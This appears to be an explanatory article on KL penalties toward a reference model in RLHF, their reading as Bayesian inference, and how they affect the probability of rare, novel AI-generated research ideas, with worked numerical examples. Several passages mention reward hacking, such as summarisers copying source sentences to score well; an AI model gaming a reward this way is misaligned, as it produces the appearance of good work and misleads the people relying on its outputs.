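# KL penalties toward a reference model and the novelty of AI-generated research ideas

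## What is a KL penalty, and why is it added when a language model is trained on a reward?

A KL penalty is an amount that developers subtract from the reward when they train a language model by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system produces outputs, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the outputs that score well. The penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a second, frozen model, usually a copy of the model from before this training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, after the two mathematicians who introduced the underlying measure of difference between probability distributions. The penalty became common in training on human preferences, where it is mainly used to stop the model from drifting into text that scores well but reads badly. Researchers now use the same kind of training to make language models propose research ideas,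 where the penalty may also discourage ideas that the frozen model would rarely write.

### Training a language model on a reward

A language model can be treated as a probability distribution over texts. Given a prompt and the tokens so far (words or pieces of words), the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that appear in a text gives the probability of the whole text. So every possible answer to a request such as "propose a follow-up to this paper" has some probability, nearly always a tiny one.

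The surprisal of a text is the negative logarithm of its probability, which is easier to handle than the probability itself. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural, and one bit is 0.693 nats. A text with a probability of one in a hundred has a surprisal of 6.64 bits, or 4.61 nats, and each halving of the probability adds one bit.

The standard method for training a language model on a reward is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to build OpenAI's InstructGPT models in three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and a pretrained model learned to imitate them. Next, contractors ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned from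 the rankings to predict which output people would prefer. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the imitation-trained model, called the policy in this step, wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. A reward can also come from a grader with a rubric, a program that checks answers, or an experiment.

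The same loop works for research ideas once there are judgements to learn from. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked two PhD researchers to rate 2,000 machine-written ideas each, from −2 to 2, and trained a separate reward model on each person's ratings. Three language models also served as raters. A small policy then wrote eight ideas for each research request. Another model rewrote each idea in neutral wording, the reward model scored it, and a quality judge's deductions were subtracted from the score. Training shifted the policy towards the ideas that scored better than the others in their group. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations instead of individual ratings. They trained a judge model on some 720,000 pairs of papers to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. The judge then compared the policy's candidate ideas with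 one another, and each idea's share of wins became its reward.

Reward models of this kind make many mistakes, which a policy trained hard on their scores can exploit. *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained one on 19,670 pairs of ideas and tested it on pairs whose order was known from peer review or citations. The better version beat all 23 evaluators it was compared with, but it ordered only 67.8% of the review-based pairs and 72.4% of the citation-based pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%.

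### Measuring the drift

The reference model is the frozen model from which the penalty measures. KL divergence puts a number on how far the policy has moved from it. For two distributions P and Q over the same outputs y, the definition is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all outputs. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. In the penalty, P is the policy and Q is the reference model.

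Suppose that a prompt has only three possible answers, two familiar ideas A and B and a rare idea C, and that training has raised C from 1% to 25%:

| Output | Reference model | Policy | Natural log of the ratio | Contribution in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.336 | −0.168 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.25 | −0.148 | −0.037 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.25 | 3.219 | 0.805 |

The contributions add up to 0.60 nats, or 0.86 bits. Nearly all of the charge comes from C.

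KL divergence is not symmetric, so its direction matters. The penalty uses reverse KL, which weights each log-ratio by the policy's own probability. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, that the penalty is large where the policy puts substantial probability on outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. Dropping a likely output adds little to the penalty. In the example, a policy that wrote only A would never produce B, which made up 29% of the reference model's answers, but its penalty would be only 0.36 nats. The penalty for a policy that wrote only C would be 4.61 nats. If the two distributions were swapped in the formula, dropping B alone would make the divergence infinite.

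Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so the training program samples texts from the policy and averages the log-ratio over them. The log-ratio of a whole text is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so small shifts add up. If the policy gives each of 100 tokens a probability 10% higher than the reference model does, the text has a log-ratio of 9.5 nats. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations usually give the reward model's score at the end of the text and spread the penalty across the tokens.

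### The price of a nat

Training with the penalty aims to maximise

expected reward − β · KL(policy‖reference model),

where β (beta) is a coefficient that sets how much reward one unit of divergence costs. Let the rare idea C earn a reward of 1 and the familiar ideas earn nothing. Moving C from 1% to 25% raises the expected reward from 0.01 to 0.25. At β = 0.1 the move costs 0.06 and is well worth making. At β = 1 it costs 0.60, and the policy would do better to stay where it was.

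The best policy is the target distribution, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. When β is very large, this policy is almost the same as the reference model, whatever the rewards. As β gets very small, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, even if the reference model rarely produces them or their scores are wrong. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

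The penalty's weight, β, varies widely in practice. In *Lecture 10*, a companion to the textbook, Lambert cites a fixed β of 0.05 in one current code base and notes that several 2026 recipes for training reasoning models and software agents have dropped the penalty. Among the projects on research ideas, Tong and colleagues set β to 0.001 for the policies that propose ideas, and Gu and colleagues set it to zero. Complaints about the penalty's effect on new ideas therefore don't apply to every idea-writing model, since some were trained without it.

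### Where the penalty came from

The KL penalty was first used to train sequence models in music generation. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) started with a recurrent neural network trained to predict the next note of a melody, but its tunes lacked theme and structure. Rules of music theory could serve as a reward, but no set of rules captures what makes a melody good, and a network trained on the rules alone would overwrite what it had learned from real music. They therefore kept a frozen copy of the original network and penalised KL divergence from it, an idea from a branch of control theory called KL control. They used the same method to design drug-like molecules. The penalty was partly meant to keep the samples diverse, which was one of their stated aims.

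Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to large language models and rewards learned from human preferences. People picked the best of four continuations of a text, and a reward model learned from their choices. The policy, a version of GPT-2, was then trained on the reward model's scores minus β times the log-ratio. For the style tasks, 5,000 human comparisons were enough, while the policy produced two million samples in training. In these tasks the team varied β to keep the divergence near a chosen value, 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment, over continuations of about 24 tokens. For summarisation they fixed β at 0.1 or 0.03, with the reward scaled to a variance of 1.

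In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) kept the formula but measured the divergence from a model already trained to imitate human summaries. InstructGPT also measured divergence from an imitation-trained model and applied the penalty at each token, as *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes, and this became the usual form of the penalty.

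### What the penalty is for

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) noted that the motivation for the KL penalty was "not widely understood" despite the popularity of RLHF. A later paper, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), mentions in passing that the penalty stabilises results, preserves fluency and reduces reward hacking, where the model finds outputs that score well without being good.

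Fluency is the clearest example. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Lambert notes that when training goes wrong, models repeat themselves, switch languages mid-answer, or fill their answers with special characters.

Of the reasons for the penalty, preventing reward hacking matters most for research ideas. A reward model learns from a limited set of outputs, often samples from the model that later serves as the reference, and its scores are most reliable for similar outputs. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty partly to keep the policy from producing outputs too different from those the reward model was trained on. The penalty limits the damage from a bad reward but does not correct the reward. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty when they trained summarisers on 60,000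 human judgements, but the summarisers still copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the labellers were not told to mark it down.

The penalty may also reduce forgetting, the loss of abilities that the model had before. Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the KL divergence between the original and the trained model predicted how much the model forgot, with an R² of 0.96. But they measured the divergence in the opposite direction to the penalty, so the result supports keeping drift small in general more than it supports this particular penalty. The penalty was not enough for InstructGPT, which did worse on several standard language tests until Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning.

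Stiennon and colleagues also wanted the penalty to keep the policy exploring and to deter it from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. *SuperHF* (2023), which tested a supervised alternative to reinforcement learning, shows this effect. With no penalty, the model earned the highest rewards but wrote nearly the same thing repeatedly. With a coefficient of 0.35, it earned slightly less, and its answers stayed about as varied as the original model's. Removing the penalty therefore does not necessarily make output more diverse, though keeping the variety a model already has is a more modest achievement than reaching ideas it hardly ever produces.

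### Which model the policy stays close to

The reference model is "most often the instruction tuned model", in Lambert's words, and sometimes a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. Ziegler's summarisers used the raw pretrained model, which broadly imitates its training text, but that is unusual now. Tong and colleagues started their idea-writing policies from Qwen3 "Thinking" models, which had already been through extensive training after pretraining.

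The penalty is therefore tied only indirectly to the pretrained distribution. Suppose an idea has a probability of one in a thousand under the pretrained model, and instruction tuning cuts this to one in a hundred thousand. The penalty is measured from the second figure, which is 4.6 nats lower in log probability. If a trained model's ideas seem timid, some of the timidity may already have been present in the reference model before training on the reward.

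A research idea is novel if nobody in the field has had it, improbable if the reference model would seldom write it, and valuable if the work it leads to turns out well. Of these three properties, the KL penalty depends only on improbability. If the ideas that are both novel and valuable are mostly improbable, the penalty falls most heavily on the outputs the reward was meant to encourage. Training may then produce a policy that proposes familiar ideas, which score nearly as well and incur almost no penalty.

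## In what sense is training with the penalty Bayesian inference?

Bayesian inference revises probabilities using evidence. It multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the evidence if that possibility holds (the likelihood), then rescales the products to sum to one, which gives the posterior probabilities. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley showed that reward training with a KL penalty has the same form, with the reference model as the prior. On this reading, choosing a reference model means assuming which outputs deserve attention before any reward arrives, and an idea that is rare under that model needs strong evidence before the policy should write it often.

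### The optimum without a penalty

Training on the reward alone optimizes for expected reward. If one output scores higher than all others, the best policy writes that output every time, because any probability on the others lowers the average. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, the best policy writes only those, and any division of probability among them gives the same expected reward.

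Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse, and they stress that the optimum would be the same even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly and the policy tried every possible text equally often. They argue that nobody would want a language model to write only the top-scoring text, even if it were the best. This is easy to accept for research ideas, since a laboratory that asks for twenty proposals has no use for the same proposal twenty times.

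### The derivation

Let P be the policy, Q the reference model and r(y) the reward for output y. The objective with the penalty is

J(P) = Σ P(y) · r(y) − β · Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ).

Taking −β outside both sums gives

J(P) = −β · Σ P(y) · [ log( P(y) / Q(y) ) − r(y)/β ].

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), it can move inside the other logarithm:

J(P) = −β · Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / [ Q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] ).

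The expression in square brackets is the reference probability, scaled up or down by the reward. It does not sum to one over all outputs. Let Z be its sum. Dividing by Z gives the target distribution described in the previous section:

T(y) = Q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Putting Z · T(y) in place of the bracket, and using the fact that the policy's probabilities sum to one, leaves

J(P) = β · log Z − β · KL(P‖T).

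Z depends on the reference model, the rewards and β, but not on the policy, so training can change only the second term. The divergence in that term reaches its minimum, zero, when the policy equals T. T is therefore the best policy, and any change that raises the objective reduces the policy's divergence from T. The penalty uses a different divergence, that of the policy from the reference model.

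Nobody can compute T directly, because Z is a sum over all possible texts. Training instead minimizes the policy's KL divergence from T. Statisticians use the same approach, called variational inference, when they can't compute a posterior directly.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley make T formally a posterior by introducing a yes-or-no event whose probability, given output y, is exp(r(y)). Probabilities cannot exceed one, so the rewards must be zero or negative. Subtracting the same constant from every reward leaves T unchanged, so any reward with an upper limit can meet this condition. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior Q(y) · exp(r(y)) / Z, which is T with β set to 1. In their example, the event is that a text is inoffensive, and the reward is the log-probability of that event. Z is the share of the reference model's texts that are inoffensive, and T is the distribution of those inoffensive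 texts.

### Three ideas and a grader

To illustrate the update with numbers, suppose that a grader estimates the probability that each of the three ideas from the previous section would survive a pilot experiment, and that the reward is the natural logarithm of that estimate.

| Output | Reference model | Grader's estimate | Reward | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.25 | Target at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
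| A | 0.70 | 0.2 | −1.609 | 0.530 | 0.089 | under 0.001 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.4 | −0.916 | 0.439 | 0.587 | 0.028 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.8 | −0.223 | 0.030 | 0.324 | 0.972 |

At β = 1, multiplying the reference probabilities (the prior) by the grader's estimates (the likelihood) gives 0.140, 0.116 and 0.008. Dividing each by their sum, 0.264, gives the posterior, which is the target distribution. The probability of the rare idea C triples, but only to 3%.

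A smaller β gives the grader's estimates more weight. Dividing a log probability by β raises the probability to the power 1/β, so with β = 0.25 the grader's estimate counts as much as four independent observations with the same result, and with β = 0.1 as much as ten. At β = 0.1, C has 97% of the probability. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes training with no penalty as the extreme case, an infinite update in which the observation is "absolute truth".

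A single estimate from one grader is one observation, so a strict Bayesian would keep β at 1. Tong and colleagues used 0.001, which would count each verdict a thousand times. The comparison is loose because their reward is a share of wins, not a log-probability, but it shows how far practice can be from a cautious update.

The derivation also separates the choice of target distribution from the method of reaching it, and training is only one such method. A simpler one is to sample from the reference model and discard outputs that fail a test. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) use a more elaborate version to steer proprietary models whose weights they cannot change. They record trial runs of an agent and train a small network on them to predict the remaining reward. They then start several runs in parallel and, at certain steps, drop the unpromising ones and duplicate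 the promising ones. As the number of runs grows, the remaining runs approach a sample from the target distribution. On simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks, the method beat prompting and, with enough computation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. These results are better evidence for the method than for the Bayesian account of training, because in practice they may keep only the best run at the end, which is closer to maximising the reward than to sampling from a posterior.

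### Is a reward evidence, and is a reference model a belief?

In ordinary Bayesian inference, the evidence is something that happened, such as a test result. When a reward model scores an idea, no one has run an experiment or observed anything else about the idea. The event in the derivation has a probability of exp(reward) only because the derivation defines it that way.

The stipulation is easy to interpret for some rewards, such as Hubinger and colleagues' example of a reward of 1 if a picture contains a cat and 0 otherwise. As β shrinks towards zero, the target distribution approaches the reference distribution restricted to pictures with cats. A reward for how beautiful people find a picture is harder to interpret. A model could learn to produce beautiful pictures, pictures that suit the particular rater's taste, or pictures that someone eager to please the rater would make, and all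 of these might score equally well. A judge trained on citations raises a similar doubt, because a high-scoring policy might be writing good ideas or merely fashionable ones. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people for the probability that an output has some definite property, and using its logarithm as the reward. If that isn't possible, they suggest at least keeping the reward bounded, which limits the size of the update.

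The prior is a more serious problem for research ideas. A useful prior would be the probability that each idea is right or fruitful, but the reference model's 1% for C is only how often the model writes C. *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak's 2024 doctoral thesis, notes that training on internet text rewards a model for imitating whatever the text contains, including falsehoods. The posterior is also a writing frequency. Under the target distribution at β = 1, C is written 3% of the time, although the grader gives it an 80% chance of surviving the pilot.

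Someone who trusted this grader and wanted the single most promising idea would pick C every time, and the prior would only hinder that choice. The prior helps if the grader is unreliable and the reference model's frequencies contain information about quality that the grader's scores lack. The frequencies probably contain some, since people tend to write down ideas they find sensible, but they also reflect fashion and repetition.

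*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* identifies another weakness in the popular approximation of reinforcement learning as inference. An agent that acts repeatedly must consider what it will learn from an action as well as the reward it will receive, and the approximation can perform poorly even in very basic problems of this kind. This hardly matters when a model writes one proposal and receives one score, but it matters more when a model runs a series of experiments and each result should guide the next.

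### The dispute on the Alignment Forum

Korbak also presented the argument on the Alignment Forum. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the early RLHF papers by Ziegler et al. and Stiennon et al., agreed that separating the target from the method was valuable, but he regarded staying close to the original distribution as "more of a hack" than a goal. He thought training should often end in a deterministic policy, because the best answer to a question is not random. If someone wants ten different answers, he argued, the reward should be designed to produce them, for instance by scoring each attempt on whether it solves the problem given that the earlier attempts failed. He valued limits on KL divergence mainly because they keep the policy exploring and make it change slowly enough for the reward model to keep up.

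Jacob Hilton, who has studied the over-optimisation of reward models, commented that many methods should work while training changes the policy only slightly. He added that a well-tuned algorithm that limits the size of each step could work without an explicit penalty. Another commenter also saw the penalty as an aid to optimisation, and thought that anyone who values diversity should include diversity in the objective.

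Evan Hubinger disagreed with Christiano. He doubted that people would ever give reliable feedback on questions as hard as whether a model is telling the truth. Without such feedback, staying close to existing data protects against optimising a bad reward. He also wanted the trained model to correspond to the original model conditioned on something, so that he could use it as a predictor. Korbak replied that the disagreement was about whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts.

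In his thesis, Korbak defended the prior on grounds close to Hubinger's. He argued that nobody can be certain of having the right reward function, and that human-written text contains a great deal of information about what people want. Staying close to that text could keep a model understandable and prevent it from acting in ways that are "unthinkable for humans". This property is attractive in an agent with access to real systems, but it has an obvious drawback in a model that proposes research, because people hope such a model will produce some ideas that nobody would have thought of.

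For research ideas, Christiano's argument about variety seems right, since a penalty can only preserve variety, while a reward for varied sets of ideas encourages it directly. Hubinger's worry about the reward also has some force, since the better reward model of Xin and colleagues misordered roughly three in ten pairs of ideas. The two positions are compatible, because a developer could reward varied sets of ideas and still penalize divergence from the reference model.

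### How close training comes to the target

Korbak, Perez and Buckley admitted that their account offered little help in choosing settings such as β. They also admitted that it didn't explain why expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training, a pattern Bai and colleagues found in 2022. Under this pattern, doubling the gain in reward takes about four times the divergence.

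Later work accounts for part of this pattern. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that the gain cannot exceed a multiple of the square root of the divergence if, under the reference model, the reward has tails no heavier than a bell curve's. Every bounded reward meets this condition. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the exact gain at the optimum, which also follows from the definition of T. Rearranging that definition gives r(y) = β · log( T(y) / Q(y) ) + β · log Z. Averaging both sides under T, then under Q, and subtracting gives

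gain in expected reward = β · [ KL(T‖Q) + KL(Q‖T) ].

In the example at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.069 and 0.063 nats, and the expected reward rises by their sum, from −1.395 to −1.263. If the rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ under the reference model, both divergences equal σ²/(2β²), and the gain is σ · √(2 · KL), the square-root pattern. But this result describes policies that have reached their target distribution, while Bai and colleagues measured policies still in training, so it does not fully explain their measurements.

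Real training runs are finite and may stop well short of the target. The policy learns only from the outputs it samples. A group of eight samples from the reference model would include C only about 8% of the time, and C's high reward has no direct effect until C is sampled. A network may also be unable to represent T exactly, however long it trains. Korbak accordingly says that RLHF conditions the reference model on the reward "in the limit". He distinguishes this from the claim that policies trained in practice are best seen as conditional models. Hubinger and colleagues call that claim the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and consider it plausible but uncertain.

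Hubinger and colleagues note, as a reason for doubt, that trained models often get stuck on one kind of high-scoring answer, which they say should not happen in the limit. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) has since weakened that evidence by showing that, with a weak penalty or equal rewards, the target distribution itself tends to concentrate on a single high-reward region. Developers can also drop the penalty and keep the policy near the reference model by stopping training early. Hubinger and colleagues do not believe the convergence result covers this case, though they suspect the practical difference is small.

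A less visible error comes from the way training programs estimate the penalty. The token-by-token log-ratio from the previous section, log(P/Q), is known as K1. An alternative, K3, uses the inverse ratio ρ = Q/P and computes ρ − 1 − log ρ. Both give the correct KL divergence on average, and K3 varies less from sample to sample. But the program uses the penalty's gradient to adjust the policy's parameters. A change in the parameters affects the average penalty by changing both the estimate for a given text and how often the policy writes that text. Subtracting the estimate from the reward captures only the second effect, while putting it in the loss, the quantity that the program differentiates directly, captures only the first.

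Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, worked out what follows for each combination and trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems at several values of β:

| Estimator and place | Gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct on average | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero on average, so only noise | Often unstable |
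| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

K1 works in the reward because the effect this placement ignores averages to zero. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a popular algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, uses K3 in the loss. This combination trained stably but gave worse models than K1 in the reward. At β = 0.05, K1's average relative advantage for the Qwen model was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training subject. For the Llama model it was 16% and 4%. These comparisons used samples from the current policy. When the samples come from an older version of the policy, as is common in large training runs, all four gradients are biased, although the same two combinations remained stable.

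Shah and colleagues show that using K3 in the loss minimises forward KL at each token instead of the intended KL, which has the two distributions swapped. Forward KL mainly penalises dropping things the reference model often writes. For the policy in the previous section that raised C from 1% to 25%, forward KL is 0.25 nats, compared with 0.60 for the intended penalty. A GRPO run with this penalty therefore does not optimise toward the target distribution, and it may penalise rare ideas less than the formula suggests. The claim about rare ideas is an inference from the mathematics, since the experiments compared accuracy on questions with known answers.

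## Does the penalty count against improbable ideas more than probable ones?

Whether the penalty counts more against improbable ideas depends on the baseline. It does not single them out relative to the reference model, because the best policy multiplies each idea's probability under that model by a factor that depends only on the idea's reward. It does put them at a disadvantage relative to a ranking by reward alone, and the disadvantage grows with their surprisal. The penalty could help or hurt relative to a ranking by scientific value, depending on whether improbable ideas tend to be good and whether the good ones receive higher rewards than the bad ones.

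### The odds of two outputs

The target distribution gives each output the probability Q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Z is the same for every output, so dividing one target probability by another removes it. Taking logarithms gives the log-odds of two outputs a and b:

log( T(a) / T(b) ) = log( Q(a) / Q(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* bases its analysis on this formula, which gives the relative probability of any two outputs under the best policy even though nobody can compute Z.

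Suppose the reference model proposes idea A with probability 1/10 and idea B with probability 1/10,000, and a grader gives A a reward of 0.6 and B a reward of 0.9. Assume for now that each idea has only one wording. The reference model favours A by 1,000 to 1, or 6.91 nats of log-odds, while B's reward is 0.3 higher. At β = 0.1, this difference in reward adds 3 nats to B's log-odds relative to A, which multiplies B's odds by about 20 but still leaves A about 50 times as likely as B. At β = 0.04, it adds 7.5 nats, which makes B about 1.8 times as likely as A. The two ideas are equally likely when β is 0.3/6.91, or about 0.043.

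If all other outputs earn nothing, the target probabilities are as follows:

| β | Idea A | Idea B | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.100 | 0.0001 | A leads 1,000 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.168 | 0.0002 | A leads 741 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.959 | 0.019 | A leads 50 to 1 |
| 0.0434 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Level |
| 0.04 | 0.356 | 0.644 | B leads 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.01 | Almost 0 | Almost 1 | B leads by over 10 billion to 1 |

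Both ideas get a substantial share only within a narrow range of β, so a developer who wanted the policy to propose both would have to choose β quite precisely. Another pair of ideas would need a different value.

GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in a small simulation with two groups of good outputs. The more common group had a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of about −4.05, and the rarer group had a reward of 1 and a log reference probability of about −5.95. The formula puts the crossing point at β ≈ 0.132. As predicted, the trained policy gave higher probability to the more common group at β = 0.15 and to the rarer one at β = 0.10.

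### Comparison with the reference model

The rearranged definition from the previous section gives the change in a single output's log probability:

log( T(y) / Q(y) ) = r(y)/β − log Z.

Only the reward term on the right differs between outputs. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) applies the same identity to models that generate material structures. Training shifts the log-odds of two structures by exactly the difference in their scaled rewards, so calculating it does not require knowing how probable either structure was beforehand.

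In the example at β = 0.1, A's probability rises 9.6-fold and B's rises 193-fold. B gains more because it has the higher reward. If the two rewards were equal, both probabilities would change by the same factor, so by this measure the penalty is not biased against rare ideas.

An idea's probability may rise by a large factor and still be small. After its 193-fold rise, B makes up only 1.9% of the policy's proposals. A laboratory that asked the policy for twenty proposals would see B at least once about a third of the time, compared with 0.2% of the time if it asked the reference model.

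*SAGE* (2026), a paper on long reasoning tasks, proves a limit on how far rare successes can move the target distribution. Let p be the total reference probability of all outputs that earn any reward, and let R be the highest reward. The probability of any set of outputs then changes by at most

( exp(R/β) − 1 ) · p.

If B were the only rewarded idea, this limit would be 0.009 at β = 0.2, so even perfect training would move less than 1% of the policy's probability. At β = 0.1 the limit rises to 0.81, while the actual change would be 0.45, so the limit is no longer very informative.

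### Comparison with a ranking by reward

Multiplying the log target probability by β gives

β · log T(y) = r(y) − β · surprisal(y) − β · log Z,

where the surprisal is in nats and comes from the reference model. The target distribution therefore ranks outputs by their reward minus β times their surprisal. At β = 0.1, A's surprisal of 2.30 nats takes 0.23 off its reward, and B's surprisal of 9.21 nats takes off 0.92. A ends up at 0.37 and B at −0.02, although B had the higher reward.

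The handicap, measured in reward, grows with the logarithm of rarity. Going from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 increases it by as much as going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and each extra bit of surprisal adds 0.693β. This handicap describes the best policy and differs from the penalty applied during training, which is zero for writing B if the policy writes B exactly as often as the reference model does.

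When the reward has an upper limit, some ideas cannot catch up. At β = 0.1, B would need a reward 0.69 higher than A's, which is impossible if rewards stop at 1, because A already has 0.6. With rewards between 0 and 1, no output can catch up with another that the reference model writes more than exp(1/β) times as often. This ratio is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 485 million at β = 0.05, the value in the code base that Lambert cites.

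At the β of 0.001 that Tong and colleagues used for their idea-writing policies, B would need to outscore A by only 0.007. A penalty this weak gives familiar ideas little advantage, but it makes the target distribution extremely sensitive to the scores. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that at this β, if two outputs have equal reference probabilities, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring one more than 10^43 times as probable. Small grading errors would therefore matter far more than how rare the ideas are.

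All these figures assume reverse KL, the intended penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues also derive the target distribution for forward KL, in which an output y has probability β · Q(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. In the example at β = 0.1, B would get 87% of the probability and A 3%, compared with 2% and 96% under reverse KL. Under forward KL, the penalty for moving a lot of probability to B is small as long as the familiar outputs keep some.

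The usual GRPO penalty follows forward KL only token by token, so it need not have exactly this optimum for whole texts.

### Ideas with equal rewards

If A and B earn the same reward, the second term of the log-odds formula is zero, so A remains 1,000 times as likely as B at any positive β, however weak the penalty. Such ties are common because many rewards have only a few levels. A proof passes the checker or fails, and a grader with a five-point scale gives many ideas the same score. Forward KL also preserves the ratio between equally rewarded outputs.

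*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this result for a training algorithm. Its simplified problem has several good options, each with a reward of 1, and one bad option with a reward of 0. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model. If training with the penalty converges, the good options keep their starting proportions relative to one another. This is because reward minus β · log(P/Q) must then be the same for every option, so options with equal rewards must have equal ratios of P to Q. Variety among the good options therefore cannot increase, but without a penalty the policy ends up with just one of them.

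*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the proportions also stay the same with pass-or-fail rewards as β approaches zero. The target distribution then approaches the reference model conditioned on success, as in the earlier example of cat pictures. If A and B were the only ideas to pass, A would have 99.9% of the probability and B 0.1%. Even a very small penalty therefore determines how probability is divided between tied ideas, which the reward alone does not.

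The value of β needed for a given success rate depends on how often the reference model already succeeds. Dymetman calculates that for the target distribution to succeed 90% of the time, β should be about 0.45 if the reference model succeeds half the time and 0.23 if it succeeds one time in ten. By the same formula, β would have to be about 0.088 if it succeeds one time in 10,000. A β that works well on routine problems could therefore leave most of the probability on failures when the reference model rarely succeeds.

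Real policies may not keep the reference proportions even when the target distribution does. Dymetman argues that a language model can easily learn to write one correct answer every time, but may be unable to represent the exact mixture of all correct answers. With a small β, any gain in the success rate outweighs a loss of variety, so training favours a few answers that the model can produce reliably.

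Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, where a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. The policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, which makes it hard to match the first. Nine sequences pass, but at β = 0.2 the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three whose tokens are all the same. At β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one. The policy could have come much closer to the conditioned reference model, but a higher success rate scored better under the objective. Dymetman acknowledges that this is an argument with an illustration, and he offers no formal guarantee that large models behave the same way.

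GX-Chen and colleagues found a similar loss in a real language model. They asked a model with 3 billion parameters to choose randomly between 1 and 2 and rewarded either answer equally. Across several values of β, all but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty collapsed onto a single answer, usually 1, which the original model favoured. The formula predicts an unchanged ratio between the two answers, so the collapse went further than the objective required. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good outputs that the reference model rarely writes.

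Some training methods change the ratio by design. In self-distillation, a copy of the model is given a correct answer and uses it to guide the model's own attempts token by token. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) shows that the best policy under this method can favour common correct answers even more than the original model did. The demonstrations usually resemble common answers, so those answers receive more support than unusual ones that are equally correct. In a small simulation with two equally rewarded regions, GRPO covered both at every positive β, while self-distillation collapsed onto one regardless of β. Keeping its original share relative to A is therefore a fairly good outcome for B, even though that share is one in a thousand.

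### From wordings to ideas

A language model assigns probabilities to texts, but a researcher cares about ideas, and one idea can have a vast number of wordings. The idea probability is the sum of the probabilities of all texts that express the idea:

Q(idea) = Σ Q(y), over all texts y that express it.

Suppose A's probability of 1/10 is spread evenly over a million wordings, while B has only ten wordings, all equally likely. Each wording of A then has a probability of one in ten million, and each wording of B has a probability of one in 100,000. Each text about B is 100 times as probable as each text about A, even though idea A is 1,000 times as probable as idea B. A rare phrasing therefore doesn't indicate a rare idea. Unusual vocabulary, a long explanation or a spelling mistake can make a text very improbable even when its content is familiar.

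Most of the surprisal of a summary of a recent deep-learning paper comes from its exact wording. In *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026), the open-weight model GLM 5.3 needed a median of 1,147 bits to reproduce such a summary word for word, but only 102 bits of guidance to reach the central idea in any wording.

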